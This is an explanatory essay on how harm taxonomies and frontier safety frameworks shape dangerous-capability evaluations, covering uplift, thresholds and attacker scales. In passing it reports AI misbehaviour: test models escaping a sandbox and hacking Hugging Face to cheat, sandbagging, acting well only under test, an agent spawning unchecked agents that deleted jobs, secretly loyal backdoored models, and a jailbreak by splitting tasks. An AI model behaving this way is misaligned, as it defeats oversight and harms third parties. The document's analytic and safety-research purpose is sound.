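# How the choice of harm taxonomy shapes what dangerous-capability evaluations measure

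## From a list of harms to a test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, or help a person do it. The best-known evaluations cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research carried out by models without human direction. AI companies run these tests before releasing a new model and use the results to help decide whether to release it and with what precautions. Because nobody can test for every possible harm, a team works from a harm taxonomy, which sorts possible harms into named categories, and writes tests for those categories. A harm with no category usually gets no test, so the choice of taxonomy limits what the evaluations can find.

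Frontier safety frameworks are published policies in which developers of "frontier" models, the most capable of their day, tie test results to precautions. They first appeared in late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two years later, Stelling, Murray and colleagues counted twelve companies with such a policy (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the Forum and reflects how the companies see their own work.

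### Ability, performance and refusal

An ordinary performance test measures how well a model does a job that its users want done. SWE-bench, for example, has a model repair real faults in software projects. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) also lists SWE-bench among the tests that developers use to judge whether a model could act dangerously on its own. The same exercise can therefore serve both purposes, depending on what the team infers from the score. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws the line where a skill "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Whether a skill does so depends on who has the model. A model can explain uranium enrichment to anyone but cannot supply centrifuges, so its explanation would be of little help to a hobbyist but might help a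 state that already has the plant and the engineers.

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a test that counts refusals measures the effect of that training, not what the model could do for someone who got round it. Getting round it is often not hard. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) notes that such models will often comply once an adversary rewords the request or adds text to it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* accordingly separates two objectives. A maximal capability evaluation looks for the upper limit of what a model can do before the developer adds safeguards, using whatever extra training, tools and prompting a plausible attacker could use. A safeguard evaluation measures what is still possible once the safeguards are in place. (A safeguard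 is any measure that lowers risk, such as filtering outputs, vetting users or protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.) Some developers keep special versions of their models that rarely refuse, for use in maximal capability evaluations. A team that tests the ordinary public version instead can easily mistake refusal for a lack of capability. The Frontier Model Forum also warns of a worse form of this problem, "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on the test.

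What a model can do also differs from what it tends to do when nobody pushes it. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, calls this tendency propensity and treats it as needing its own tests. The distinction roughly follows the one between misuse, in which a person deliberately causes harm with the help of an AI system, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and user did not intend. An obedient model can be dangerous in the hands of a criminal, and a misaligned one may be too weak to do much damage. But a single incident can involve both dangerous capability and misalignment. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. The test was meant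 to measure hacking ability, and the models demonstrated that ability against a real company, for a purpose nobody had given them.

### The types of evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum also sorts evaluations by method. Benchmarks are standardised sets of tasks, usually scored by machine, that make models easy to compare. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to get harmful results from a model to find its weaknesses. People with relevant expertise often do it by hand, and it is better for finding problems nobody had thought of. A controlled trial measures how well people do a task when one group uses the model and another has, say, only a web search. The difference between the groups is the uplift, or how much the model increases a person's chance of success.

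Measured uplift depends heavily on where the task ends. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a trial where 153 participants had to do the laboratory work itself, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many completed the several stages. Both tasks bear on "biological risk", but a team would get a very different idea of that risk depending on which one it chose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on real cases, uses "uplift" more loosely to mean how much more harm attackers did with AI than they would have done without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. The investigators have to estimate this because they have no control group.

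Developers judge a model by combining several evaluations into what the Frontier Model Forum calls a frontier capability assessment. The kind that takes the least work compares a new model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer infers that it is no more dangerous. This works as long as the benchmarks track the danger, and the Forum concedes that the connection is often indirect. For example, "capture the flag" hacking puzzles reproduce only parts of a real attack.

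A bottleneck assessment starts from expert opinion about which step stops most would-be attackers, such as practical laboratory skill, and tests whether the model gets a novice past it. The assessment can be wrong if the experts picked the wrong step, or if an attacker combines two models that each fail alone or waits for better tools to appear after release. In a threat simulation assessment, people work through a large part of the attack from start to finish, with and without the model, so the result depends less on any one step. This is closer to a real attack but takes far more time, people and caution. The Forum describes a natural progression from relative to bottleneck to simulation assessments as models grow more capable, but notes that real programmes often run them side by side. All these assessments start from a threat that someone has already chosen.

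Developers do most of this testing themselves, since they know the model best and control its release. Government institutes do some of it, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute. They have an advantage in testing for chemical and biological weapons risks, where information can be closely guarded. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that a company may lack the expertise to judge such risks, while government agencies can study them in classified settings. Independent evaluators do the rest, which gives outsiders a check on developers' assessments of their own models.

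### The chain

Between a taxonomy and a decision about a real model lie several steps, and each takes its material from the one before.

1. **A list of harms.** Somebody writes down what could go wrong, under the headings of a taxonomy.
2. **Inclusion criteria.** These are the conditions that a harm must meet before a developer or a law treats it as worth testing for. The Frontier Model Forum names four features: the model adds risk beyond existing tools, the damage could be severe and large in scale, a credible path leads to it, and it could strike suddenly or be impossible to undo.
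3. **A threat model.** For each harm that remains, specialists work out a specific account of who does what, with what help from the model, and what damage follows.
4. **A test.** The team picks out the part of that account where the model would matter and builds an evaluation around it.
5. **A threshold.** A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. The word has other uses: the Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes compute thresholds, which go by the amount of computation behind a model, from risk thresholds, which set a limit on the estimated likelihood and size of the harm.
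6. **A commitment.** The developer undertakes to do something once a model crosses the threshold, for example to add safeguards or to hold back the release.

The order of these steps makes omissions hard to reverse. Specialists do not write threat models for a harm that failed the inclusion criteria. Without a threat model, a test team has nothing to build from, and without a test, no one can show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Developers can look for omitted harms by studying how people use released models or by consulting experts from fields outside the current list, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that some do. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by IISD, recommends incident reporting alongside threat modelling and capability evaluations, and a real incident can lead developers to add a harm they had missed. However, companies' written commitments to look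 for new kinds of risk are weak. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve company policies on whether they set out a process for doing so, and none got more than 10%.

A harm lost in this way leaves no trace in the results. When a developer's release report doesn't mention a harm, the team may have tested for it and found little, or nobody may have looked. If the report states that the model stayed below every threshold, readers will still tend to conclude that the model is safe. Without a test, there is no evidence about the harm either way, and even a real test gives weaker reassurance than it seems to, because, as Grey and Segerie argue, evaluations can confirm that a model has an ability but can never prove that it lacks one.

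Outsiders have trouble telling these cases apart. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies monitor only two to four areas of risk, and that most do not explain why they left others out. The study graded published documents, and a company may do more than it writes down. Many developers also have broader risk policies for harms outside their frontier frameworks. A harm's absence from a framework therefore shows that the company has set no threshold for it there and made no promise tied to one, but not that the company ignores the harm.

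### A hospital's computer network

On 26 October 2026 a cyberattack hit the University of New Mexico's health system, which runs the state's only burn unit and its only top-level trauma centre. *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026) reported that the system diverted ambulances to other hospitals for about two hours and suspended outpatient surgery for the rest of the day. Such an attack can disrupt care whether or not the attackers use AI, and attackers have used AI against similar targets. The Japan Times (2025) reported that a hacker used Anthropic's coding tool in 2025 to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care and emergency services, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in ransom. Kovacs (2026), in *Amazon*, described the company's finding that AI agents run by China-linked hackers had discovered and exploited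 an unknown flaw in medical-imaging software.

Suppose an evaluation team wants to cover an AI-assisted attack on a hospital. If its list of harms has an entry for cyberattacks, the attack belongs there, but if that entry covers only "critical infrastructure", someone has to decide whether hospitals count.

The inclusion criteria are harder to meet. The Frontier Model Forum gives tens of billions of dollars as its example of large-scale economic damage, and closing one hospital to ambulances for an afternoon would cost far less. A single flaw that let attackers into hundreds of hospitals at once might cause damage close to that scale. So a team will drop the case at this point if it judges attacks one at a time, but may keep it if it judges them as a class.

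If the team keeps the case, the threat model has to name an attacker. One example is a small extortion gang that has a stolen staff password and a way to collect payment, but nobody skilled enough to get from one office computer to the server with the patient records. The AI model supplies that skill. The gang locks the records, doctors can't see prescriptions and scans, and the hospital sends ambulances elsewhere. This account is reasonable, but the team would learn little from tests based on it about a state-backed group patiently searching imaging software for unknown flaws, which is closer to what Amazon described.

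The team next writes its test, and the same story could lead it to test the model's own hacking, how much the model helps a novice hack, or the harm that reaches patients. The team then sets a threshold, which might be that people without hacking experience who use the model take over a practice copy of a hospital network clearly more often than those without it. The company might commit not to release a model above that level until it has vetted users and put monitoring in place. It is difficult for outsiders to check whether the company keeps such a promise, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* observes of these frameworks in general.

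### Three ways to divide harms

The hospital attack's place on the list depends on how the taxonomy divides harms. If it divides them by capability, meaning the ability a model would need, the attack goes under hacking, next to bank theft and espionage. If it divides them by actor, meaning who or what causes the harm, the attack goes with harms caused by other criminals, apart from those caused by states, careless employees and models acting on their own. If it divides them by victim, the attack goes with other dangers to patients, including ones with no attacker, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

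Real schemes mix these. The Frontier Model Forum says its members agree on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber threats; and "advanced autonomous behavior". The first two are things a model might help with, while in the third the model itself is the actor. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, files the 2025 extortion case under "Malicious Actors & Misuse" and separately codes its cause as human and intentional.

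Mixing causes a practical problem when the headings overlap. The break-in at Hugging Face was both a cyberattack and a case of autonomous behaviour. If a company assigns those headings to different teams, each team may assume that the other is handling such cases.

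## Dividing harms by what the model can do

Most developers sort harms by the ability a model would need to cause them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Most of these policies describe levels of dangerous capability that would call for new precautions. Teams that sort harms this way measure how skilled a model is in areas such as cyber or biology. They consider who might use those skills, and against whom, later or not at all.

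### From nine capabilities to a handful

The idea took its present shape in May 2023, when Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the rest at OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. They proposed testing new models both for dangerous capabilities and for the tendency to use them harmfully, and they named nine capabilities to look for:

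- **Cyber-offence:** finding weaknesses in computer systems and exploiting them.
- **Deception:** making people believe false things, for example by passing as a human.
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** changing what people believe, or getting them to do things they would otherwise refuse to do.
- **Political strategy:** the planning someone needs to gain and use political influence.
- **Weapons acquisition:** getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones.
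- **Long-horizon planning:** carrying out plans with many steps and adapting them along the way.
- **AI development:** building new AI systems or improving existing ones.
- **Situational awareness:** knowing, among other things, whether it is in training, under test or in real use.
- **Self-proliferation:** escaping from its developer's control, copying itself and finding the money or computing power to keep running.

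The list includes situational awareness, which does no harm by itself, because a model that can detect when it is being tested could limit its good behavior to tests.

OpenAI made the idea company policy that December in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which had four "tracked" categories: cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), persuasion, and model autonomy. The company wanted the smallest set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine, so it grouped several abilities under one heading. Tests for deception went under persuasion, and tests for self-replication and AI research went under model autonomy.

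OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has three tracked categories, which the company measures at every release the framework covers. It also has five "research categories", which are abilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. Either nobody can yet measure them rigorously, or they are dangerous mainly because they weaken other safeguards. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these categories.

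Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has three headings for misuse and a fourth that combines AI research and misalignment. Under each heading, the company identifies the main routes to severe harm and defines the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm by those routes.

| Ability | OpenAI, December 2023 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
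|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, within CBRN | Tracked | Misuse, within CBRN |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, within CBRN | Research category | Misuse, within CBRN |
| Hacking | Tracked | Tracked | Misuse |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Outside the framework | Misuse, "exploratory" |
| AI research | Tracked, within model autonomy | Tracked, as "AI self-improvement" | AI research and misalignment |
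| Long tasks without human direction | Tracked, within model autonomy | Research category | No level of its own |
| Self-replication | Tracked, within model autonomy | Research category | No level of its own |
| Evading tests and oversight | Deception tests, within persuasion | Two research categories: "sandbagging" and "undermining safeguards" | "Stealth and situational awareness" |

Political strategy, one of the original nine capabilities, has no row because neither company gave it a category. Persuasion covers part of it, but a model that persuades poorly could still give a would-be autocrat excellent advice about which generals to promote.

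OpenAI's list may soon change again. On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The reasons were the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the framework's highest level of hacking ability. In its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised a broader approach but gave no new categories.

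No rewritten version appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the April 2025 text is the newest. OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September, when it confirmed Astra's level in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, arranges the company's safeguards by stage (research, internal use and public release). The rewrite could take a similar approach, though the post sorts safeguards rather than harms.

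OpenAI also has a second list, written for regulators. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. The categories are cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Of the company's two frameworks, only this one includes manipulation, so anyone judging OpenAI's coverage has to read both.

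### Testing before anyone is hurt

The main argument for dividing harms by capability is that a developer can test for a capability in a laboratory before releasing the model. This matters most for harms that have never happened. Nobody has yet caused a pandemic with the help of an AI model, so a taxonomy built only from past incidents would have no category for it, and the first case could be very severe. OpenAI says in a footnote that experience with released models is useful, but that some risks need strong safeguards before anyone has seen the harm.

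Testing for capabilities also means the team has to guess less about who might use the model. If a model can find unknown flaws in well-defended software, that is worrying whether the user is a spy agency or a gang, or the model acts without any user. Shevlane and colleagues apply this reasoning when they advise developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned.

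OpenAI's reasons in 2023 were more practical. The extra training and prompting that bring out a model's full ability differ between biology and hacking, and separate categories let specialists write the tests for their own field. They also let a company worried about one area, such as biology, restrict that area without making the model less useful for everything else. And because a rise in any single category triggers OpenAI's commitments, a model that is dangerous in one area triggers them even if it is harmless in the other three.

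The advantage is limited because some of the categories don't correspond to laboratory tests. In its "Biological and Chemical" category, OpenAI gives priority to biological evaluations and uses them as indicators for the whole category, so it might miss a model that is unusually capable in chemistry. OpenAI also says that no one can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting. Google DeepMind's first threshold for AI research is that a model "has been used to accelerate AI development", substantially speeding up progress. A model can meet that threshold only after it has been used. The company can reasonably watch its own researchers for signs of this, but that is closer to monitoring than to testing a model before use.

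### Misuse that needs no special ability

Capability schemes are designed to find rare and difficult misuse, but much real misuse is common and easy. The best early evidence came from *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google. It classified about 200 media reports of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024 by tactic, meaning what the person did with the AI system, and by apparent goal. Its taxonomy separates tactics that exploit what a system can do, such as impersonating someone or forging evidence, from tactics that attack the system itself, such as tricking it into ignoring its safeguards.

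The most common tactics were faking people and faking evidence. The most common goal, in 27% of cases, was to influence public opinion, and making money and committing fraud were also frequent goals. Most cases took little technical skill and relied on features that anyone could use. A fraudster who clones a relative's voice needs a product that clones voices well, and honest customers want the same thing. A product that cloned voices too poorly to be dangerous would not be worth buying.

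These figures are now out of date, and they never measured total harm. Journalists hear about a fake video of a politician because it is made to be seen, but they rarely hear about espionage. A count of cases also gives a forged advertisement the same weight as a stolen medical database.

Later evidence comes mostly from AI companies' own investigations, which have a different bias because they include only the misuse that the company caught. In its October 2025 report on malicious use, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. It found people adding AI to familiar methods to work faster, and no sign that its models had given them new kinds of attack. Speed and scale both count as uplift in Anthropic's looser sense, even though an attacker can gain them without learning to do anything new.

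But some misuse has become more advanced since Marchal and colleagues published their 2024 study. The extortionist who used Anthropic's coding tool in 2025 did much more than forge a photograph, and the hackers Amazon described in 2026 had AI agents that could find and exploit an unknown flaw. Capability schemes were designed to identify this sort of ability. Tests for advanced hacking therefore address a real danger, and the 2024 study does not show that real misuse is always crude. Ordinary misuse has continued, but capability tests are much better suited to advanced misuse.

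The companies' rules make the consequence fairly explicit. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches none of the defined levels automatically counts as an acceptable risk, because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to those harms. This is reasonable for the harms the framework covers, but it provides no information about voice fraud. In OpenAI's framework for regulators, the lowest of three tiers of hacking ability includes material help to active attackers who use known methods. One example is a coordinated campaign against several organisations, and the 2025 extortion case could fit that description quite well.

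### Volume, combination and setting

A model can also do harm by letting people do much more of something they can already do. If one in 20,000 fraudulent messages succeeds, a gang that writes 2,000 a week by hand will defraud about one person every ten weeks. With a model that writes no better than its members but produces two million messages a week, the gang will defraud about a hundred people a week. A test that compares the quality of the model's messages with the gang's would show no difference.

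OpenAI's 2023 framework nearly addressed this. Its persuasion category started from the observation that a model could make everything up to its own skill level "nearly zero-cost to generate", and it compared a moderately persuasive model to a large, cheap workforce. Its hacking scale had a "medium" level for models that only saved professionals time, for example by doubling their speed. The 2025 version dropped persuasion and the lower levels. Volume still counts in one place, because a model that automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets would cross the hacking threshold. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes AI as changing the "speed, scale, and economics" of cybersecurity, but nothing equivalent covers the economics of fraud.

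Testing capabilities separately can also understate how much a model helps with a whole attack. If an attack has five independent steps and an amateur has a 50% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. A model that raises the chance at every step to 80% raises the chance of completing the attack to about 33%, roughly ten times as high. A team that tested only one step would record an improvement from 50% to 80%, which is useful to an attacker but may be below any threshold.

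Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. The group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available security software. It broke the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent, and told the model that the work was defensive testing. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a study of AI agents with real tools in which individually safe steps likewise added up to unsafe outcomes.

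OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its risk categories were likely to interact, and said it had grouped risks partly for "operational efficiencies". The current framework addresses some interactions and excludes others by definition. For instance, self-replication counts under its own heading only if the model could cause severe harm without using an ability that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. This prevents duplicate testing, but it leaves unclear which category would cover a model that survives by combining a little hacking with a little fraud.

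The framework handles the combination of hacking and autonomy better. In 2025 OpenAI warned that a model with both might get past the company's isolation and monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to control. OpenAI therefore requires a report on safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches a high level in any tracked category. The Hugging Face break-in a year later showed that the warning was justified.

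Tests that simulate an entire attack can detect combinations of capabilities, which is a good reason to run them. But they detect only the combinations that someone thought to simulate, and a team organised by capability will tend to simulate attacks that fall under a single capability.

Jin and colleagues define dangerous capability as a potential for harm. Actual harm also depends on the user's intentions, where the model is deployed and any filter applied to its output. They tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological questions, measuring what each model knew, how well it resisted an automated attacker over several turns of conversation, and how usable its answers were when it complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted. Some of the resistance came from providers' filters outside the model, which silently dropped requests at rates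 of up to 78.6%. Taking the filters into account changed which models looked most harmful, so the same model could pose a very different risk behind another company's filters.

Google DeepMind does consider a model's setting, including how widely it will release the model and what rival models already offer, but only after the model has reached one of its capability levels. If a model of modest ability goes into a toy for small children, the framework has no step for considering the toy. Likewise, a chatbot that keeps up an affectionate conversation with a lonely fourteen-year-old is using abilities that every current model has.

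The setting also mattered in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and no monitoring was running on the model that escaped. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. When precautions depend on a model's estimated ability, underestimating the model leaves it with too few.

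### Does ordinary misuse belong to product safety?

Developers reply to most of this criticism that frontier frameworks were never meant to cover everything. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described its work on "non-frontier risks" as a separate activity. Its April 2025 framework adds that the company's other safety measures address many harms below the framework's severity threshold, and that the threshold is high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. When OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would instead handle it through the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave; its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying; and its investigations of misuse. Google also has other practices for other risks.

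A framework that could stop a release over every possible fraud would either stop all releases or, more likely, stop being enforced. Product teams also have better tools for harms that come from volume. Someone monitoring accounts can see that four hundred of them are posting variations of the same lie, which a laboratory test can't reveal. OpenAI argues on these grounds that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing before it, and this is surely right for finding a particular operation.

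Product safety, as the companies describe it, doesn't include the same kind of commitment. OpenAI has undertaken not to release a model that crosses its hacking threshold without adequate safeguards, but it has published no level of persuasive skill that would have this effect. Its Safety and Security Committee can still delay a release over safety concerns, but outsiders have no stated level for judging whether it should have. Even in the framework for regulators, where manipulation is one of the four official categories, OpenAI sets out three tiers for each of the other categories and none for manipulation.

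Monitoring can only detect an operation that has already begun, so it lacks the main advantage of capability testing. It also works only on the company's own service, so it does not cover models that people download and run themselves. Usage rules are even weaker against the mildest cases. Marchal and colleagues found a growing class of troubling uses that were neither plainly malicious nor against the terms of service, and a team that enforces those terms has no reason to look for them.

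The reply explains well who should control ordinary misuse, but it is a poor reason not to measure it. A developer could test how much a model lowers the cost of a convincing fraud, publish the result and leave the response to its product team, without treating the result as grounds for stopping a release. Google DeepMind has partly taken this approach to manipulation. It calls research on the subject "nascent", much as OpenAI does, and expects social defences to help against large-scale misuse, but it has still set a provisional threshold.

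## Dividing harms by who causes them

A threshold for helping someone make a biological weapon has to specify who is being helped. A model that saves a trained virologist a month of work may be useless to a person who has never worked in a laboratory. Schemes that divide harms by actor start with the skill, resources and intent of the person or group behind the harm. The large developers organise their frameworks mainly by capability, but they consider actors when they define weapons thresholds and decide whom to guard a model's weights against.

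### Novices, experts and states

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has two thresholds for CBRN weapons, each for a different kind of actor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) keeps the division but changes the actors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework contrasts novices with experts.

| Document | Less capable actors | More capable actors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams |
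| Anthropic, February 2026 | Individuals or small groups with limited resources, making known types of weapon | Groups with moderate resources, such as expert-backed teams, making new types |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background, making known types of weapon | Experts making new types |

Developers have different reasons to worry about helping novices and helping experts. Helping novices increases the number of people who could carry out an attack, which is the reason Anthropic gave in 2025. Helping experts makes the worst possible attack worse, and in its February report Anthropic has in mind weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

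Suppose 1,000 novices each try an attack with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and five expert teams each try one with a 20% chance. On average, the novices would succeed 0.1 times and the experts once. A model that raises the novices' chance to 1 in 100 would add almost ten successful attacks. A model that only doubles the experts' chance would add one, but that attack might use a disease with no vaccine. A team that ran trials only with novices would miss the second model's danger.

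The February 2026 report dropped the word "state", which widened the upper group to include, say, a rich sect that employs trained chemists, but also meant that the report no longer named governments. Anthropic had changed the wording again by August. According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the threshold for new biological weapons now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. This describes what the actor lacks rather than who the actor is, so a model that only made a fully staffed team much faster might not count.

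The actor's skill and resources vary across these thresholds, but intent to kill is assumed in all of them. That is reasonable for a laboratory test, since testers can't recruit real terrorists. Anthropic's misuse investigators, by contrast, start with people they have caught abusing Claude, the company's AI model, and give a label to each group, which Anthropic calls a "Generative Threat Group". This gives better evidence about intent than a laboratory test can.

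### Attackers who want the model itself

"Moderately resourced" could mean almost anything. The most exact scale of attackers comes from work on a narrower problem, the theft of model weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's filters or monitoring, so every other safeguard depends partly on preventing theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, ranked attacks by the effort behind them:

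| Level | Typical attacker | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

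RAND pairs each level of attacker with a level of security that should stop it. A company can test whether it could resist a criminal syndicate by hiring ten professionals to spend a few months trying to breach its security.

Anthropic's 2025 policy has a similar but coarser scale. Its successive standards aim to stop opportunistic attackers, then non-state groups, then states. According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's current protections are meant to stop criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown methods of attack. Anthropic says that no frontier developer meets that higher standard. Because the scale names the attackers, readers can see which ones the company doesn't claim to stop.

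Insiders are hard to place on any scale based on money. RAND groups them with syndicates, but an engineer who already has permission to copy the weights doesn't need a million dollars or a team of ten.

### Human or AI, intended or not

The weapons thresholds and RAND's scale are both designed for cases where someone is attacking. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database based at MIT, covers a much wider range of causes. By March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. It classifies each risk by cause as well as subject, and the AI Incident Database's labels for the 2025 extortion case, "human" and "intentional", come from this scheme.

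The causal half has three parts, which the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines as follows:

- **Entity:** whether the harm comes from a decision or action by a human or by an AI system.
- **Intent:** whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the harm happens before or after the developer deploys the model.

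Each part also has an "other" option for unclear cases. Without it, there are eight combinations, and a criminal who misuses a released model fits only one (human, intentional, after deployment). An evaluation programme that considers only malicious outsiders therefore does not cover the other seven.

The first version of the repository, from 2024, shows how much that could leave out. It attributed 51% of its 777 risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. Unintended harms (37%) slightly outnumbered intended ones (35%), and 10% of the risks arose before deployment. The people who write lists of AI risks are therefore concerned with much more than criminal misuse. The proportions may have changed since the database more than doubled in size. They also reflect what researchers and officials have written about, not how often harm happens, so they are a poor guide to which tests matter most.

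### Contractors, customers and governments

Some of the missing actors work for the developer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should block help with biological weapons did not run for contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and only the firms that supplied them had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. A red team that plays only anonymous customers would not have found this gap.

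In another case, the harm had no obvious culprit. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led it to start further agents without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because nothing was monitoring the agents. There was no attack, and staff noticed only because the jobs were gone.

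The developer can also cause harm. On 10 August 2026, US lawmakers wrote to Anthropic to ask about three incidents in which its models had hacked companies during tests, including whether anyone had been negligent (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). Frontier frameworks generally treat the developer as the party that reduces risk, and contain little about developers that take on too much risk or whose leaders have bad intentions.

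Lawful customers are an even harder case. A police force that uses a model to read every message sent in a city may pay its bills and follow local law, yet it could do far more damage than most criminals. An employer who uses a model to identify staff likely to join a union may also break no rule that the developer enforces. Some laws deliberately leave out such cases. California's SB 53, for example, excludes lawful federal activity from the catastrophic risks it covers. A company has good reasons not to judge every government that buys its products, but counting only illegal use amounts to assuming that lawful use is safe.

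### A coup as a test case

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is a useful test of these schemes because it concerns harm caused by people the schemes treat as trustworthy. The paper argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. In the past, a coup needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could stop it if enough of them refused. AI systems doing those jobs might not refuse.

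Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the leader. The head of an AI company could train models to have a secret loyalty, and these models would pass safety tests and act on that loyalty once an army had adopted them. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design to outmatch everyone else.

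A threshold that specifies a novice with a science degree doesn't help with any of these. Nor do most of the usual safeguards, since an executive can have a filter removed. One common precaution could even make matters worse, because a developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to release may keep it for internal use, which gives a small group exclusive access. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff made heavy use of an unreleased model that seemed more capable than any the company had released. Anthropic called this a normal part of research, and nothing suggests otherwise. But under a scheme focused on outsiders, an unreleased model would count as safer than a released one, while Davidson and colleagues would want to know who could use it and who was monitoring that use.

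Anthropic's February report partly covers this danger, warning that automated research under human control could "disrupt the balance of power" within and between countries. However, the precautions it lists are monitoring the models' research ability and checking them for dangerous goals. Neither would reveal dangerous goals in the people directing the models.

There are good objections to putting coups on a list of harms to test for. The most dramatic kinds of coup need AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and armies still depend on people. Courts, legislatures and company boards also seem better placed than an evaluation team to stop a coup. Relying on a company's own testers to investigate its chief executive would be strange. The paper's proposal to share the most capable models among several independent parties would also give thieves and terrorists more places to steal them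 from.

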